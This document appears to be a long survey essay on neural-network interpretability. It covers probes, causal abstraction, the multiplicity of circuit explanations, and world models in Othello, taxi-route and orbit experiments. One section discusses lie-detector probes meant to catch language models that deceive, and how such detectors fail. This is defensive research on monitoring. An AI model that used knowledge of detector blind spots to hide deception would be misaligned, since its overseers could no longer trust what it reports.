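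An intervention can also change more than the intended feature, because one vehicle may carry several contents. To detect this, Harding proposes training probes for the other contents and checking that their outputs stay the same after the intervention.

Harding ties representation to a particular task, which suits experiments. Yetman objects that a map of Toronto should help explain journeys between any two points, not just the journey an experimenter tested. But Yetman's own account must also specify a range of circumstances, because no behaviour is robust everywhere. The language model BERT, for example, often judged that one sentence followed from another if it reused the other's words. This rule works on common test sets and fails on sets built to expose it, so whether it supports robust behaviour depends on which sets the range includes.

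Harding and Yetman disagree more sharply about misrepresentation. Harding includes it because representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. Yetman denies that either does so alone, because success and failure also depend on how the system uses the representation. Someone who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways can do well with a map that is accurate only for the highways.

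Yetman is right about the explanation, but the examples do not show that a representation could be incapable of error. Calling the second map "mostly inaccurate" already assumes that it can misrepresent the city. Yetman also points out that knowledge is a representational state and cannot be false. Harding could answer that the belief might have been false, in which case it would not have been knowledge. Without some standard of error, the disjunction problem returns, and a "dog" state that a horse triggers would represent both animals.

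### What a lie detector would have to find

Researchers have tried to train probes that detect whether a language model believes a statement, partly hoping to catch models that deceive. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for such a belief. The model should have an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false, and the tag should be accurate, coherent, uniform and used by the model. A tag can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

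Accuracy requires the tags to be mostly right where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain its success. Accuracy is hard to test because researchers can check it only on settled facts, which are also easy to verify online and widely believed. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained accurate probes on statements that contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Training the probes on other negated sentences did not solve the problem.

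Coherence means that the tags are logically consistent. If a model gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give the negation 0.1, and rephrasing a sentence should not change its tag. Researchers can test this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the two probabilities should add up to 1. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues built a probing method on this idea. However, the sentences that are true in a consistent fictional world follow the same rules, so coherence cannot single out truth.

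Uniformity means that one way of decoding the tags works across subjects. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against uniformity. They admit that the standard partly serves researchers, because a model might track truth in a piecemeal way that better methods could one day decode.

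The fourth standard, use, requires the tags to affect what the model writes. Suppose someone who wants to save money asks whether to buy a record player for $50 or one for $75. A researcher then pushes the tag for "75 is bigger than 50" towards false. If the model now recommends the $75 player and says it is cheaper, it was using the tag.

A lie detector would compare a model's statement with the truth tag in its activations. A company might want to use one to check whether a model that screens job applicants believes the reasons it gives. Because the company has no labelled examples of such beliefs, it must train a probe for the tag on settled facts and assume that the tag works the same way for job applications. If the probe has learned "widely believed" instead of "true", it may fail on the questions where people need it. And if the model does not use the tag, a mismatch shows only that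 the activations contain information that the model's answer did not reflect.

Even if researchers could read a model's beliefs perfectly, they could not predict what it would say from those beliefs alone, because true beliefs help a deceiver as much as an honest speaker. A model that repeats a falsehood it believes would pass the test, as it should, because it is mistaken rather than lying. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that testing whether a model uses a representation of belief requires a broader understanding of what the model is doing than testing for, say, the representation of a plural noun.

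### Answers that ignore what a probe can read

In *Represented but misread* (November 2026), Laubrock compared probes with models' own answers to the same questions. Laubrock tested six open-weight base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, each before and after post-training. A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training, which begins with supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues, turns it into an assistant.

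The main question was whether a person or an AI had written a German text. There were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of local newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Laubrock did not count the models' one-word answers, because many models gave nearly every text the same one. The score was instead the strength of a model's preference:

preference = log P("AI") − log P("human")

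Now pair each AI text with each human text. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the AI text gets the higher score, and sensitivity, written d′, is:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations of a bell curve. d′ is 0 if a model orders half the pairs correctly and about 1.35 if it orders 83% correctly. A negative d′ means the model tends to order pairs incorrectly. A general bias towards "human" lowers every score equally, so it doesn't change d′.

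| Texts | Probes (median) | Classifier using word frequencies | Answers of base models | Answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | 1.73 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | near maximum | −0.36 to 0.60 | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | near maximum | −0.12 to 1.64 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

The probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, two thirds of the way through each network. Laubrock always tested the probes on texts from sources not used to train them, and their performance fell to chance when he shuffled the labels, so they had not memorised the texts. The models' answers, by contrast, were mostly close to chance or worse. Post-training lowered d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average over the six model families. The average decline was similar with other wordings of the prompt, but d′ fell with all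 three wordings in only 8 of the 18 comparisons.

The word-frequency classifier, which uses no language model, separated the texts at least as well as the probes did. For authorship, the probes therefore show that the activations preserve differences already present in the text. This is much less than Harding or Yetman require of a representation, so the word "represented" in the title is open to question. The signal was not uniform either, since probes trained on newspaper segments in three of the models put AI and human texts in the wrong order when applied to chat messages.

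A second task used public data and required more than word counts. The models judged 748 pairs of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", with one true and one false statement in each pair. Probes on every base model ordered all the pairs correctly, which gives the maximum d′ of 4.54. The base models' own answers scored 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus, and rose to 3.36 and 4.54 respectively after supervised fine-tuning. Two other base models answered perfectly without fine-tuning.

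Laubrock applied a probe trained on plain geographic statements to the negated ones, and it gave −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus before fine-tuning. The probe's direction seems to mark whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". Such a direction would also explain why Herrmann and Levinstein's probes failed on negations.

These two base models also show how a lie detector could go wrong. They answered "False" to almost every statement, even though a probe could tell which statements were true. A detector that compared the models' answers with the probe's output would flag their answers to nearly all the true statements as lies, although the simpler explanation is that the models did not use the information the probe found.

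Laubrock copied internal states between a base model and its fine-tuned version at selected points in the prompt to find where fine-tuning had changed the models. On the textbook summaries, d′ was 0.43 for the base version of Apertus and −0.04 for the fine-tuned one. Halfway through the network, copying the fine-tuned model's states for the text into the base model left d′ at 0.43, while copying its states for the question after the text lowered d′ to −0.42. So at that depth, fine-tuning had changed how the network used the text when processing the question more than how it encoded the text. The result differed in OLMo 2, where states for the negated statement itself accounted for 82% of the improvement at layer 12 of 32.

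Laubrock also fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news texts. Adding the judgments raised d′ from −0.30 to 4.28 on new articles of the same kind and from −0.06 to 2.18 on the local newspaper, but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.58 on the chat messages. A small amount of training can therefore teach a model to use available information in its answers, but the way it learns to use that information may be wrong for another type of text.

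### Testing a whole algorithm

Causal abstraction tests a proposed algorithm with several linked variables, rather than one state at a time. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Participants see two pairs of objects and judge whether the same relation, equal or unequal, holds within each pair. The answer is yes for two matching shapes and two matching faces, or for two different shapes and two different faces, and no if only one pair matches.

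An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the first pair is equal and 0 otherwise, B₂ does the same for the second pair, and the answer is "alike" if B₁ = B₂. Geiger and colleagues built a small network that takes four numbers, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1. Its first layer measures the differences within the pairs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

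The second layer compares the two differences and also passes each one on:

k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = h₁ + h₂, k₄ = h₃ + h₄

The last weights are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

An output of 0 means "alike", and anything above 0 means "not alike".

| Input | First layer | Second layer | Sum before the last ReLU | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
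| 1, 1, 0, 0 (both equal) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | alike |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 (both unequal) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | alike |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 (first unequal) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | not alike |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 (second unequal) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | not alike |

To link the network with the algorithm, let B₁ be 1 when h₁ = h₂ and let B₂ be 1 when h₃ = h₄. Correct answers alone do not show that the network works this way, so researchers swap states between inputs. For example, B₁ and B₂ are both 1 for the input 1, 1, 0, 0. When researchers replace h₁ and h₂ with their values from the input 1, 0, 0, 0, which are 1 and 0, the network's output becomes 0.01, or "not alike". Changing B₁ from 1 to 0 in the algorithm also gives "not alike".

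The swap can also show that a proposed mapping is wrong. Suppose someone proposes that h₁ alone represents whether the first pair is equal, with 0 meaning equal. For the input 0, 1, 0, 0, the first pair is unequal but h₁ is 0. Replacing it with the 0 from an equal pair changes nothing, so the network still outputs "not alike". The algorithm with B₁ set to 1 outputs "alike", so the mapping fails.

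In general, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if this equation holds for every permitted intervention i:

τ(Run(network after i)) = Run(algorithm after ω(i))

The map τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and the map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Intervening on the network and then applying τ must give the same values as translating the intervention with ω and then running the algorithm. Researchers often report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network's and the algorithm's outputs match.

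Given the contents of the inputs and outputs, h₃ and h₄ meet Harding's three criteria: together they carry information about whether the two faces match, the network uses that information, and they can be wrong. For example, if both faces are smiling but someone sets h₃ and h₄ to the values for a mismatch, the network gives the wrong answer.

The variables of an algorithm rarely correspond this neatly to units in a trained network. In earlier work, Geiger and others trained a network on the same task and could not match the algorithm's variables to sets of individual units. After rotating the axes of the activation space, they could match the variables to directions in that space.

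### The same behaviour with different variables

If researchers allow rotations, they must decide what else to allow. Geiger and colleagues describe a rival circuit with variables D₁ and D₂. D₁ is 1 if the inputs in the first pair are equal, but it affects nothing. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂.

| First pair | Second pair | B₁ | B₂ | D₁ | D₂ | Answer |
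|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | alike |
| equal | unequal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | not alike |
| unequal | equal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | not alike |
| unequal | unequal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | alike |

No variable in the rival circuit stands for whether the second pair is equal. But the original algorithm's B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ = D₂, so one can translate the rival circuit's states into the original algorithm's and back without loss. Interventions can also be translated, though awkwardly. To imitate setting B₁ to 1, one fixes D₁ at 1 and rewires D₂ to depend only on whether the second pair is equal.

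Nobody disputes the rival circuit's wiring or behaviour, but whether it represents the sameness of the second pair depends on which mappings and interventions researchers allow. It does not if they may only set existing variables to chosen values, but it does if they may also rewire functions as they translate.

### How many explanations fit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit a network small enough to search thoroughly. The network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. XOR can be computed in more than one way, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". These methods use different intermediate propositions, so an explanation should establish which method the network uses and where.

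In one study of a network that computes XOR, researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is deleted. They found 85 that did so perfectly. On average, they found about 536 ways to interpret a circuit's units as logic gates consistent with its activations. They then worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of units that matched them under interventions. Both algorithms fitted, with 159 perfect mappings in total.

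Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These explanations are not all equally damaging, since some circuits may differ only by an unimportant connection. A circuit that works after everything else is removed also may not be the one the intact network relies on, and Méloux and colleagues suggest also checking what the excluded parts do. But the 159 mappings passed the stricter intervention test, and they include two different algorithms.

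Méloux and colleagues matched variables to groups of units. Sutter and colleagues proved a far more extreme result in 2025 for unrestricted nonlinear mappings. As Geiger and colleagues summarise it, the theorem assumes that a network performs the task, is large enough to hold the algorithm and loses almost no information between layers. Any algorithm for the task is then a causal abstraction of the network under some mapping. Such mappings can be extremely hard to find in practice, but because they exist, a perfect match is no evidence for an algorithm unless something limits the search. Searle raised the same problem for mappings without causal requirements when he argued that a wall could be said to run WordStar, and philosophers had hoped that causal requirements would solve it.

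### Prediction and simplicity

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but still regard causal abstraction as a suitable definition of implementing an algorithm. In their view, a match guarantees that researchers could in principle control the network in the algorithm's terms, but it may not provide a good explanation, because people usually want to know what a system will do with inputs they have not tried.

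Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes or two faces are the same, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child uses the algorithm with B₁ and B₂, they should be able to judge pairs of arrows as soon as they can use arrows as inputs. If they fail, the original test showed a narrower ability, and the child's internal state represented sameness only for certain things.

The small network fails a test like this. It is right for every input made of zeros and ones, so someone who had tested only those would wrongly expect it to be right for 0, 1, 0, 200. Both pairs in that input are unequal, so the answer should be "alike". But the differences are 1 and 200, and the last sum is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, so the network outputs "not alike". It makes this mistake whenever both pairs are unequal and one difference is more than 199 times the other.

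There is some evidence that well-chosen mappings help with prediction. Geiger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Huang and others, who used only linear mappings to locate variables in language models. These variables helped predict whether a model would still succeed when the task changed superficially, such as when a price appeared in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. Using only linear mappings is therefore a reasonable starting point, but it may not suit every network. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, for example, can store symbols in a nonlinear way, using the size of a vector to record position.

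Simplicity is also supposed to help because a short algorithm that covers many cases is more likely to cover the next one, and there is evidence that learning systems, including neural networks, tend towards compressible solutions. Simplicity also lets researchers identify a network's errors. Suppose a network treats one unequal pair as equal. An algorithm with that exception written into it fits the network perfectly, but under that algorithm the network never misrepresents anything. Researchers who prefer the simpler algorithm, without the exception, can call the network's treatment of that pair a mistake.

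Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. They ask whether researchers should reject an entirely different algorithm because it needs one more node. Simplicity is more useful for ruling out the contrived translations in Sutter's theorem than for choosing between two short algorithms for XOR.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks share an explanation, without choosing a particular explanation. They make variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour, then check whether each variant's activations are closer to those of its own original or those of the other network. If the two networks work in the same way, both outcomes should be equally common, and the score is 1. If every variant is closer to its own original, the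 score is 0.

Researchers tested the method on networks that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms built into the networks sorted the numbers and two counted them. The score averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On a task in which language models complete a sentence with the right name, it averaged 0.13 between the GPT-2 and Pythia families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. These results agree with earlier studies of the circuits in both families. The method still requires researchers to know which parts do not matter, so the problem of multiple circuits remains. It also relies on the similarity of activations, which can be a poor guide to computation.

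### Important features with weak signals

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to report two features of the same input. One was easy, because a weighted sum could detect it, and the other was highly nonlinear. The network reported both perfectly on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in activations across inputs and the nonlinear one explained about 5%, although the output layer performed the same kind of task for each.

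For example, a layer might have two units with activations 3e and k, where e and k are independent features, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The activations have variances 9 and 1, so e accounts for 90% of the total variance. Yet a later unit can recover either feature perfectly from the sign of one activation.

The difference arises partly because networks tend to learn simple features first. When the researchers trained the hard feature first, the difference shrank. Networks can also compute a nonlinear feature such as XOR in several ways, which produce different patterns of activations. Finally, a common feature can dominate a rare one for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

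The imbalance affects any method that treats variance as a sign of importance. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, showed clear clusters for the easy feature but barely showed the hard one. The imbalance also distorted comparisons between networks. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Some networks trained on identical hard tasks looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy tasks. A sparse autoencoder could also miss the hard feature, because omitting a feature with little variance adds little to its reconstruction error.

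Homomorphic encryption is an extreme case. It lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The intermediate states determine the result exactly, but they look random to anyone without the key, so a simple probe would find nothing in them.

Interventions are less affected by the size of a signal. In the layer whose two units have activations 3e and k, reversing the sign of the second unit changes the network's answer about k every time, even though that unit accounts for only a tenth of the variance. But researchers have to think of testing that unit, and their methods for choosing candidates may lead them to the first unit instead.

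## Whether language models track the world their text describes

Suppose a story says that someone took the only key out of a chest, and a language model then writes that the chest is empty. The model may have kept an internal record of the chest's contents, or it may have relied on regularities in how such stories usually continue. Researchers call such a record a world model, but they have used the term for several different things. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a definition that experiments can test.

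### What counts as a world model

The definition compares two ways of arriving at a simplified picture of the world. One starts from the world itself, W, and the other from the activations of a layer, Z, which the network computes from its observations of the world. The layer contains a world model if:

g(Z) = φ(W)

Here φ is a simple description of the world, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan, and g is a simple function of the activations, such as a weighted sum. If g could be arbitrarily complicated, it might compute φ itself rather than read it from the activations, as an overly powerful probe can. In practice, g's output only needs to match φ approximately.

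So far this amounts to little more than a probe succeeding, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add conditions to exclude trivial cases. Suppose a hall light is on when exactly one of two switches is up. A network receives the positions of the switches and whether there is a toy on the floor. It predicts whether someone will trip, which happens when there is a toy and the light is off. One of the network's inner units is active exactly when the light is on.

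This world model is "learned" because no equally simple function of the input gives the same answer. A weighted sum of the switch positions cannot compute "exactly one". If the input had included the brightness of the hall, the unit might only have been copying it. The model is "emergent" because no simple function of the output gives the answer either. When nobody trips, the light may be on or off. Training the network to report the light would have more or less forced it to have such a unit. The model is "causal" if changing the unit changes the prediction as a change in the light would.

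The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that weighted sums of a language model's activations approximate the locations of places and the dates of events. But counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of the world, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say more work is needed to show that the language model learned its map.

Their definition is also modest in that it covers only the current state of the world, not the ability to simulate what an action would do. It allows for a "local" world model that operates only for certain subjects, which they suspect is the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system. The definition concerns the inside of the network, so perfect behaviour is not enough to meet it. A program could play noughts and crosses flawlessly by looking up moves in a table of every possible sequence, without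 containing any model of the game.

### Beakers and chests

The first of the main experiments is now dated, since it used BART and T5, small models from 2019 and 2020. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested whether these models represent the situation a text describes. One set of texts, Alchemy, described beakers of coloured liquid and then gave instructions for draining, pouring and mixing them. The other came from TextWorld, which generates text adventures with rooms, doors, keys and chests. The researchers fine-tuned the models to continue these texts, froze them, and trained linear probes to judge propositions such as "the chest is empty". In TextWorld, a proposition could be true, false or still unknown to the player.

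| What the probe read | Alchemy: whole state correct | Alchemy: single beaker correct | TextWorld: whole state correct | TextWorld: single object or pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 after fine-tuning | 14.3% | 75.5% | 53.8% | 96.9% |
| T5 before fine-tuning | 4.3% | 74.1% | 38.9% | 94.3% |
| An untrained network | 0.4% | 64.9% | 11.3% | 74.5% |
| Nothing (a guess that nothing has changed) | 0.0% | 62.7% | 9.7% | 74.1% |

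A whole state counts as correct only if every proposition about it is correct. By this measure, the main probe's best accuracy was 53.8%, and a variant that read only the last mention of each object reached 58.6%. Ordinary pretraining on text contributed more than fine-tuning did, which suggests that the models had not learned the skill just for these tasks.

The scores for single beakers are less impressive than they seem, because most beakers never change and guessing that nothing has happened is right 62.7% of the time. Later work by Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster found that most of the reported accuracy came from trivial cases, according to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026).

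The editing experiment is better evidence. Li, Nye and Andreas wrote two texts with the same opening. The first ended by emptying the first beaker, and the second by emptying the second beaker. They took the model's vectors for the first text and replaced those for the second beaker with the corresponding vectors from the second text. No actual text had produced this mixture, but it should represent both beakers as empty. T5 then wrote instructions compatible with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the unedited texts. The vectors for a beaker therefore influence what the model writes about it. However, they might record only that someone drained the beaker, and not that it is now empty, since every beaker emptied in this experiment had just been drained.

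### A board that the network never saw

Board games allow a stricter test, because the state of the world is known exactly. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves gives the square where each disc was placed, but the disc may have changed colour many times since.

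Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary tokens, with no indication that there was a board. After training, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization of the training games cannot explain this, because a second network, trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

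They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, but probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at the network's best layer. Probes of this kind misclassified 25% of squares when applied to an untrained network, so the low error was not due to the probes alone.

To test whether the network used this information, Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing or illegal move as an error. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position with the edit and 2.68 without it. On boards that no legal game could produce, for which the network could not have learned the right moves from its training games, it averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59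 without it.

The failure of the linear probes turned out to depend on the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. Linear probes were then right about up to 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for black and white. The reason is a familiar one. On odd-numbered turns "mine" means black, and on even-numbered turns it means white, so:

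the disc is black if and only if ("mine" is true if and only if the turn is odd)

"If and only if" is one of the two truth tables that no single threshold unit can compute. A network that stores "mine" and "odd turn" as separate directions therefore has enough information to determine the colour, but a linear probe for the colour will fail.

With the right labels, editing also became simple. Adding a vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations flipped a disc and left 0.10 errors per position. Adding the vector for "empty" removed a disc and left 0.02.

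Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about halfway through a game, the network often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, which means the board does not explain how it found them. Late in the game, few squares are empty and each has a good chance of being a legal move, so a shortcut may be enough. Edits to the board still worked in these positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

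The Othello network is probably the clearest example of a world model under the 2025 definition. The colours are not a simple function of the move list, different boards can allow the same moves, and the edits show that the board representation has a causal role. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had also learned the board layout. But Othello is easy to infer from 20 million game records because it has 64 squares and exact rules, while ordinary text describes a much larger world far less completely.

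### Valid directions from an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) doubted that legal moves are good evidence that a model tracks the board. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, they describe a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because a column is almost never full.

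The compression and distinction tests are based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about the languages that finite automata accept. In a world with finitely many states, two histories that lead to the same state must allow exactly the same continuations, and the compression test checks whether a model respects this rule. If two histories lead to different states, at least one continuation must be possible after one but not the other, though it may be many steps long. The distinction test checks whether the model respects this second rule.

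They applied these tests to transformers trained on routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. Each route gave a start, a destination and directions such as "north" and "east". Some transformers learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and some from random walks through the streets.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
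|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

All three networks track their location by the older standards. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time for new pairs of places. But when two routes reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination, the networks often predicted different possible turns from there, depending on the route taken.

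A probe and a compression test can give such different results because the probe measures whether a weighted sum of activations identifies the intersection. The compression test doesn't use the activations, and measures whether the continuations depend only on the intersection and the destination. A network can encode the intersection accurately and still produce continuations that depend on the route taken to reach it.

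Part of the failure may come from the training data. When a network is trained only on shortest routes, nothing in its training rewards giving any probability to a legal turn that leads the wrong way, so it will miss many legal continuations even if it has a perfect map. This explanation does not apply to the network trained on random walks, which still failed the compression test half the time.

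Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by that network's routes. It contained streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers above the rest of the city. They then drew a map from correct routes with random mistakes added at the network's error rate. This map was much closer to Manhattan, so occasional slips alone did not explain the strange streets.

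The effects on driving were mixed. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the turns with random legal ones, the network trained on shortest routes made valid journeys only 8% of the time. The network trained on random walks did so every time, and 97% of the time when they replaced half the turns. This network coped best with detours even though it produced the impossible map, so an incoherent map does not always lead to fragile behaviour, at least on this test.

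The tests do not overturn the Othello result, since the network trained on random games passed both and kept making legal moves after detours. Another network, trained on championship games, failed both, although the two had looked similar on probes and legal moves. The language models of 2024 did worse. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle about three people in three seats, but its compression score was 21%, because when two sets of clues left the same seating plans open, it often accepted different further clues.

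### Orbits without gravity

Some of the same researchers asked whether a network could go from predicting a sequence to understanding what produces it. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later took this step by explaining them with a force that also governs falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in their planets' positions.

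They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on a planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. Its forces at the remaining points were poor. In a larger experiment with 10,000 solar systems, they searched for the formula that best matched the network's answers. Newton's law is:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from the same amount of data, so the task was possible.

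Unlike probing and the taxi tests, this test by Vafa and colleagues retrains the whole network on a small new task and examines how it extends the answers to cases it has not seen. They call it an inductive bias probe because it shows which patterns the network tends to assume when the examples leave several possibilities open. An ordinary probe, by contrast, reads the network's activations without changing the network. A network can contain the relevant information and still fail the inductive bias probe if fine-tuning does not use that information.

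They ran the same kind of test on Othello. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned networks on 100 labelled examples. A network that represents games by their boards should give the same label to two orders of play that lead to the same board. On a scale from 0 for no relation to 1 for perfect agreement, a transformer that had learned the game scored 0.70 and an untrained one scored 0.71.

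Learning random labels is an odd task, however, and the result was different when the task was to identify which colour had more discs on the board. The transformer trained to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%, so the training had clearly given it useful information about boards.

The network may have learned a coarser version of the board. In the test with random labels, the networks tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. A network fine-tuned to output the board itself often got squares wrong but produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. This makes sense because training rewards only the next move. A transformer has access to all the earlier moves at every step, so it does not have to keep an accurate record of the rest of the board.

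### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the orbit result to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token. Neighbouring intervals start training with unrelated vectors, so the network has to learn that they are close together. It learned this only roughly, as the best weighted sum of the entries in a token's vector accounted for 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. A network that represents distance poorly can hardly calculate a force that depends on it.

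The remedy was to give the network the coordinates as plain numbers. Small errors then built up until simulated planets flew off or fell into the sun. Adding random noise to the positions during training prevented this. What the network represented now depended on how many earlier positions it was given. With 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 (1 is perfect) and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With two positions, R² was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force.

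The reason is in the mechanics. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + Δt² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A network given only two positions can't trace the orbit's curve directly from them, so it has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

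That makes the success with two positions less surprising. A weighted sum of the previous, current and next positions gives the acceleration, and the network's task was to predict the next position. Its representation of force is therefore close to the second trivial case, in which the output more or less requires the world model. Liu and colleagues also found this representation with probes, which leaves open whether the network would use force in a new task, the test that Vafa and colleagues required.

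Their result with 100 positions may matter more. Ellipses correctly describe these orbits, and the network that represented them made better long-range predictions than the one that represented force. It had a world model, although not the one researchers had been testing for. The difference would matter if the world changed, for example if a spacecraft fired its engine, because Newton's law would still apply but the original ellipse would not.

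### Understanding by degrees

Results like these can support opposite conclusions, depending on whether one starts from the accurate predictions or from the absurd map. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that understanding comes in degrees and that both sides are treating it as all-or-nothing. On this account, a system understands a property of its subject if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, is connected to the subject by stable rules, and supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if describing it takes less space than listing the data and if it allows predictions clearly better than chance.

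A system that has only memorised its examples has no understanding in this sense. A system with a compact model that works in a wide range of conditions has a great deal, and most systems are somewhere in between. Freeborn's fractured understanding hypothesis is that deep learning systems often do understand, but in pieces. Their internal variables do not line up with the natural variables of the subject, and they rely on many locally reliable fragments instead of a few general principles. (The word resembles the "fractured" representations of Kumar and colleagues, but their claim was about duplicated mechanisms inside a network.)

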